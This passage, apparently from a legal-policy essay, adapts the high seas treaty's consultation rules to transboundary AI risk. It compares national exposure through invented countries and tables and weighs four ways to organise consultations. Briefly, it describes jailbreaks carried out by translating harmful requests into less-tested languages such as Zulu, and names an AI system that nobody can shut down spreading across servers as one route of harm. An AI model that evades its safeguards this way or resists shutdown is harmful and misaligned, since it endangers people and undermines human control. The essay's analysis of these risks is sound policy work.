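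Before authorising an activity, a party must screen it if it may have "more than a minor or transitory effect on the marine environment" or if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood". If the screening shows that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes, the party must carry out a full assessment. The rule on poorly understood effects would suit AI well, because it makes ignorance a reason to investigate.

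Article 32 sets out the two levels. At the wider level, the party must give timely public notice through an online platform and the treaty's secretariat. Before it decides, it must also give all states, as far as practicable, a chance to comment on what the assessment should cover and on the draft report. At the closer level, it must involve in particular the adjacent states that are "potentially most affected States".

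The party identifies this group from the nature of the activity and its potential effects on the sea. The group must include coastal states whose exercise of their sovereign rights over natural resources "may reasonably be believed to be affected", and states whose own activities in the area, including economic ones, meet the same test. A country could qualify because its fishing grounds lie nearby, or because its ships work in the area.

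The party must answer all substantive comments and publish them with its responses. It must pay particular attention to comments about effects inside a country's own waters. Its consultation of small island developing states must be "targeted and proactive", so it cannot simply post a document online and wait for them to find it. The party that controls the activity still makes the final decision.

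These criteria depend on what a state stands to lose, and a poor country gets no extra weight for being poor. A state needs only a reasonable belief that the activity will affect it, which is a low standard of proof. The party that wants to go ahead applies the criteria itself, which leaves room for favouritism. But a state wrongly left out of the closer group still receives the public notice and can comment, whereas one that a government wrongly leaves out under article 8 may hear nothing.

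If a party decides after screening that it need not carry out a full assessment, the treaty also requires it to publish that decision. Other parties then have 40 days to register their concerns with that party and with the treaty's scientific body, which can make recommendations. Article 11 of the 2001 Articles has a similar procedure, but no neutral body takes part.

The model is mostly untested. The Independent reported in January 2026 that the scientific body did not yet exist, and by late September the parties had not held their first conference. The treaty is also weak evidence of what customary law requires for AI. Brunnée and Schrijver observe that states have little concrete practice under the general rule against harming areas outside national control, because they have tended to deal with such harm through treaties.

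A version for AI would need different criteria, because being next to a data centre does not make a state more exposed. States whose essential services may reasonably be believed to be at risk could replace the coastal states. States where many people use the system could replace those with activities in the area. A government could easily check the second criterion from a company's customer records, but the first would require evidence of each country's exposure.

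### How unequal is exposure to AI?

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. It covers conditions that would make a cyberattack or epidemic worse in some countries than in others, and little of it concerns harm AI has already done.

Countries differ most clearly in how much they depend on digital systems. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in 2025 that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. A country that does more online gives attackers more to disable. In September 2025 a ransomware attack on one supplier, Collins Aerospace, disrupted check-in at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports.

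Rich countries also have more worth stealing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. This list suggests that the attackers chose targets for their value rather than their weakness.

Poorer countries have less to attack but may be worse at recovering. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2025, 15% of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America. The survey measured the opinions of people who work in business and security and did not test countries' defences.

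Differences in health capacity matter most for an engineered pathogen. In spring 2025, after the United States and other donors cut foreign aid, the World Health Organization surveyed its offices in 108 countries, most of them poor. About 70% reported disruption to emergency preparedness, and about two-thirds to disease surveillance. A new outbreak in one of those countries would probably spread for longer before anyone noticed.

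But health capacity poorly predicts how a country will do in a pandemic. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' readiness for epidemics, put the United States first, yet the United States went on to have one of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich countries. New Zealand ranked 35th and kept deaths very low for two years, largely by closing its border. A state of origin that relied on the index would have expected New Zealand to do worse than the United States.

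The evidence on languages comes closest to testing AI systems directly. In a Singapore-led exercise, several members of the network of national AI institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts on topics such as crime, privacy and attempts to get round the safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm.

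For some harms, speakers of less-used languages probably face the most danger. If a system refuses to explain how to make a poison in English but explains it in another language, local criminals who speak that language benefit first. But an attacker anywhere can use a translation program, so a gap in the Zulu safeguards also endangers Canada. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got harmful answers from GPT-4 in up to 79% of cases by translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

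Access to defensive tools is unequal too. OpenAI's limits on access to GPT-6 Astra make attacks harder but also keep the best tool for finding software flaws from most defenders. A bank or ministry in the small group of testers can repair flaws before criminals find them, while a hospital outside it has to wait. Article 9 consultations could settle this, because access is itself a preventive measure. A country that could not join the group might reasonably ask OpenAI to test its most important software instead.

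### Three states and four routes of harm

These differences do not produce a single ranking of countries by exposure. Three invented countries illustrate this. Arvenia is rich and has 10 million people, good hospitals and nearly all its services online. Belmora is poor and has 60 million people, crowded cities, few hospital beds and a main language in which AI developers have barely tested their systems. Calu is an island of 100,000 people with one hospital, one undersea cable and one power station that a foreign contractor runs remotely.

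The table gives an invented number of deaths per 100,000 people in each country if a particular event happens.

| Route of harm | Arvenia | Belmora | Calu | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on power, payments and hospitals | 40 | 5 | 25 | Arvenia |
| Engineered pathogen | 600 | 2,000 | 100 | Belmora |
| AI system that nobody can shut down spreads across servers | 200 | 50 | 300 | Calu |
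| Local attackers get instructions in their own language | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | Belmora |

Arvenia is most exposed to an ordinary cyberattack because its hospitals have no paper records to fall back on. Calu does worst if nobody can shut a system down, because it cannot run its power station without the contractor and has no engineers to rebuild the station. Arvenia would lose more services but could restore them sooner. Calu does best in a pandemic if it closes its border in time.

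To find which country is most exposed overall, a government would also need the probability of each event. The first row below uses assumed probabilities of 1 in 100 for the cyberattack, 1 in 10,000 for the pathogen, 1 in 1,000 for the system that nobody can shut down and 1 in 10 for the local attacks. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Expected deaths per million people | Arvenia | Belmora | Calu |
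|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 6.7 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Pathogen ten times as likely | 12.1 | 21.5 | 6.5 |
| Calu closes its border too late, with 3,000 deaths per 100,000 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

Each country ranks first in one row. A tenfold change in one probability moves Belmora from last place to first, and estimates of catastrophic AI risk can differ by much more than a factor of ten. Calu's rank depends on a decision its government would have to make within a few days of an outbreak. A state of origin that wanted to consult only one of the three could justify any choice with reasonable assumptions.

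The rankings for each route are much steadier. The probability of a pathogen has no effect on whether Belmora would suffer more from it than Arvenia, so governments could agree on the order for one route without agreeing on any probability. Preventive measures also differ by route. Limits on who can use a system's cyber abilities matter most to Arvenia, while stricter safeguards on biology matter most to Belmora. It would make sense to hold separate talks on each route and invite different countries to lead them.

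### Four ways to organise the talks

The main proposals are to consult all states equally, to consult more exposed states more closely, to let groups of states send representatives, and to help states that cannot assess a notice on their own. A government could combine them. They differ in cost, delay, how easily the state of origin could favour friendly states, and whether the most exposed countries could take part.

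| | Cost to the state of origin | Delay | Risk of favouritism | Countries least able to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consultation | High for separate talks | Long for separate talks | Low | May stay silent |
| Tiers by exposure | Moderate | Short, unless states contest their tier | High if the state of origin assigns the tiers | Gain if their tier brings active outreach |
| Representatives | Low | Weeks for a group to agree | Moderate | Depend on their representative |
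| Help with assessment | Low if donors share it | Little if ready in advance | High if the state of origin chooses the experts | Gain the most |

Consulting all states equally is closest to the text of article 9 and gives the state of origin no discretion to abuse. But if all 192 other states asked for two days of separate talks, one team of officials would need 384 working days, or about a year and a half, and the companies would probably have replaced the system by then.

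Article 9 does not require separate talks. If all 192 states met together and each spoke for ten minutes, the speeches would take 32 hours, about a working week. A joint meeting would also make it harder for the state of origin to weigh its benefits against the harm to one small country at a time. But ten minutes each is hardly the genuine exchange that good faith requires. Written answers to each state's main concerns would help.

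Probably far fewer than 192 states would ask to be consulted. Only a few governments objected to Hinkley Point C, and the Netherlands consulted ten parties about Borssele, although a severe reactor accident might reach more countries than that. Equal consultation may therefore be less of a burden than its critics fear. But the states that did ask would mostly be those with an AI institute or a large foreign ministry, so an equal right to consultation would in practice favour the countries that need it least.

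Consulting states in tiers would let the state of origin focus on the countries in most danger. The high seas agreement supports this, as does factor (a) in article 10, since a country at higher risk should get more attention. However, the United States might put Britain and Japan in the top tier because they have expert institutes and are allies, and keep a hostile or troublesome government out of it.

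Three rules would limit the abuse. Every state would receive the full notice, whatever its tier. A state could put itself in the top tier for a particular route by giving reasonable grounds, and the state of origin would have to explain any refusal in writing. A neutral body of experts could review the refusal, as the high seas treaty's scientific body can review a decision not to carry out a full assessment.

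Even with these rules, publishing a list of the most exposed countries would help attackers choose targets, and a government might prefer a lower tier to avoid embarrassment or worrying investors. The state of origin could keep the tiers confidential, but then outsiders could not check them for favouritism. Sharing the list only with the neutral body seems a reasonable compromise.

Tiers also cannot take away a state's right to talks under article 9, though a state's tier can determine how many meetings it gets and how senior the officials are. Only a treaty the state has joined could replace that right with a right to send written comments.

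Joint representation would cut costs the most. The African Union has 55 members, and a single delegation with two or three specialists could speak for members that have no specialists of their own. A group would also have more influence than its members alone. If a country such as Malawi could not afford to contribute to the extra tests under factor (d), a group might raise the money.

But neighbours may not share the same exposure. If Arvenia and Belmora were on the same continent, a joint delegation would have to choose between limits on cyber abilities and safeguards on biology, and Arvenia would probably provide most of the experts. Groups formed around a shared danger would work better. The Alliance of Small Island States, which has 39 members in the Caribbean, the Pacific and elsewhere, already negotiates this way on climate change. Calu would have more in common with the alliance's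 members than with the nearest large country.

The group would need part of the six months to agree on a position. The state of origin could also put pressure on the representative, for instance by offering the representative's country a data centre. Each affected state holds its own right under article 9, so no representative could give up that right without the state's consent. A country that disagreed with its delegation should be able to ask for its own talks.

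The most exposed countries may be the least able to respond, and help with assessment is the only proposal that addresses this problem. Belmora's health ministry might receive 300 pages on how an AI system performed in biology tests and have nobody who could judge them. If 100 governments each hired two specialists, they would need 200 people and would compete with AI companies for them. A shared staff of 30 could probably review 20 systems a year for all 100 governments, because most technical questions are the same for every country.

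The high seas agreement is a partial model for giving countries technical help. The EU has set aside €10 million for technical assistance that countries can request, as the first phase of a €40 million ocean programme, according to The Brussels Times. The treaty also provides for a roster of experts to help parties with few resources, but these experts help a party assess activities under its own control. A small country that wants to understand another country's assessment would have to find help elsewhere, and nearly all countries would be in that position with AI.

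If the state of origin chose and paid the experts, Belmora would be relying on the American government to explain the weaknesses of an American assessment. A common fund with its own staff would be safer, though many qualified people would still come from the companies or from the countries where those companies are based. The fund would have to exist before the first notice arrived, because a government that first had to apply for help could lose half of its six months.

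Outside experts could explain what a system can do, but Belmora would have to find out for itself how many of its hospitals would run out of oxygen in an epidemic and which of its power stations use outdated software. Ideally it would do this before any notice came, and the fund could pay for the work. This is probably the most useful way to spend the first money, because the results would help against ordinary epidemics and cyberattacks even if the AI catastrophe never happened.

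Some governments would still not reply. The six-month limit in article 8 applies equally to a country that has read the notice and has no objection and to one that has nobody to read it. The duty in the high seas agreement to actively approach small island states is a better model. For each route of harm, the state of origin could telephone or visit the most exposed countries that had not answered by the third month and offer the fund's help. It could then record these efforts in its decision.
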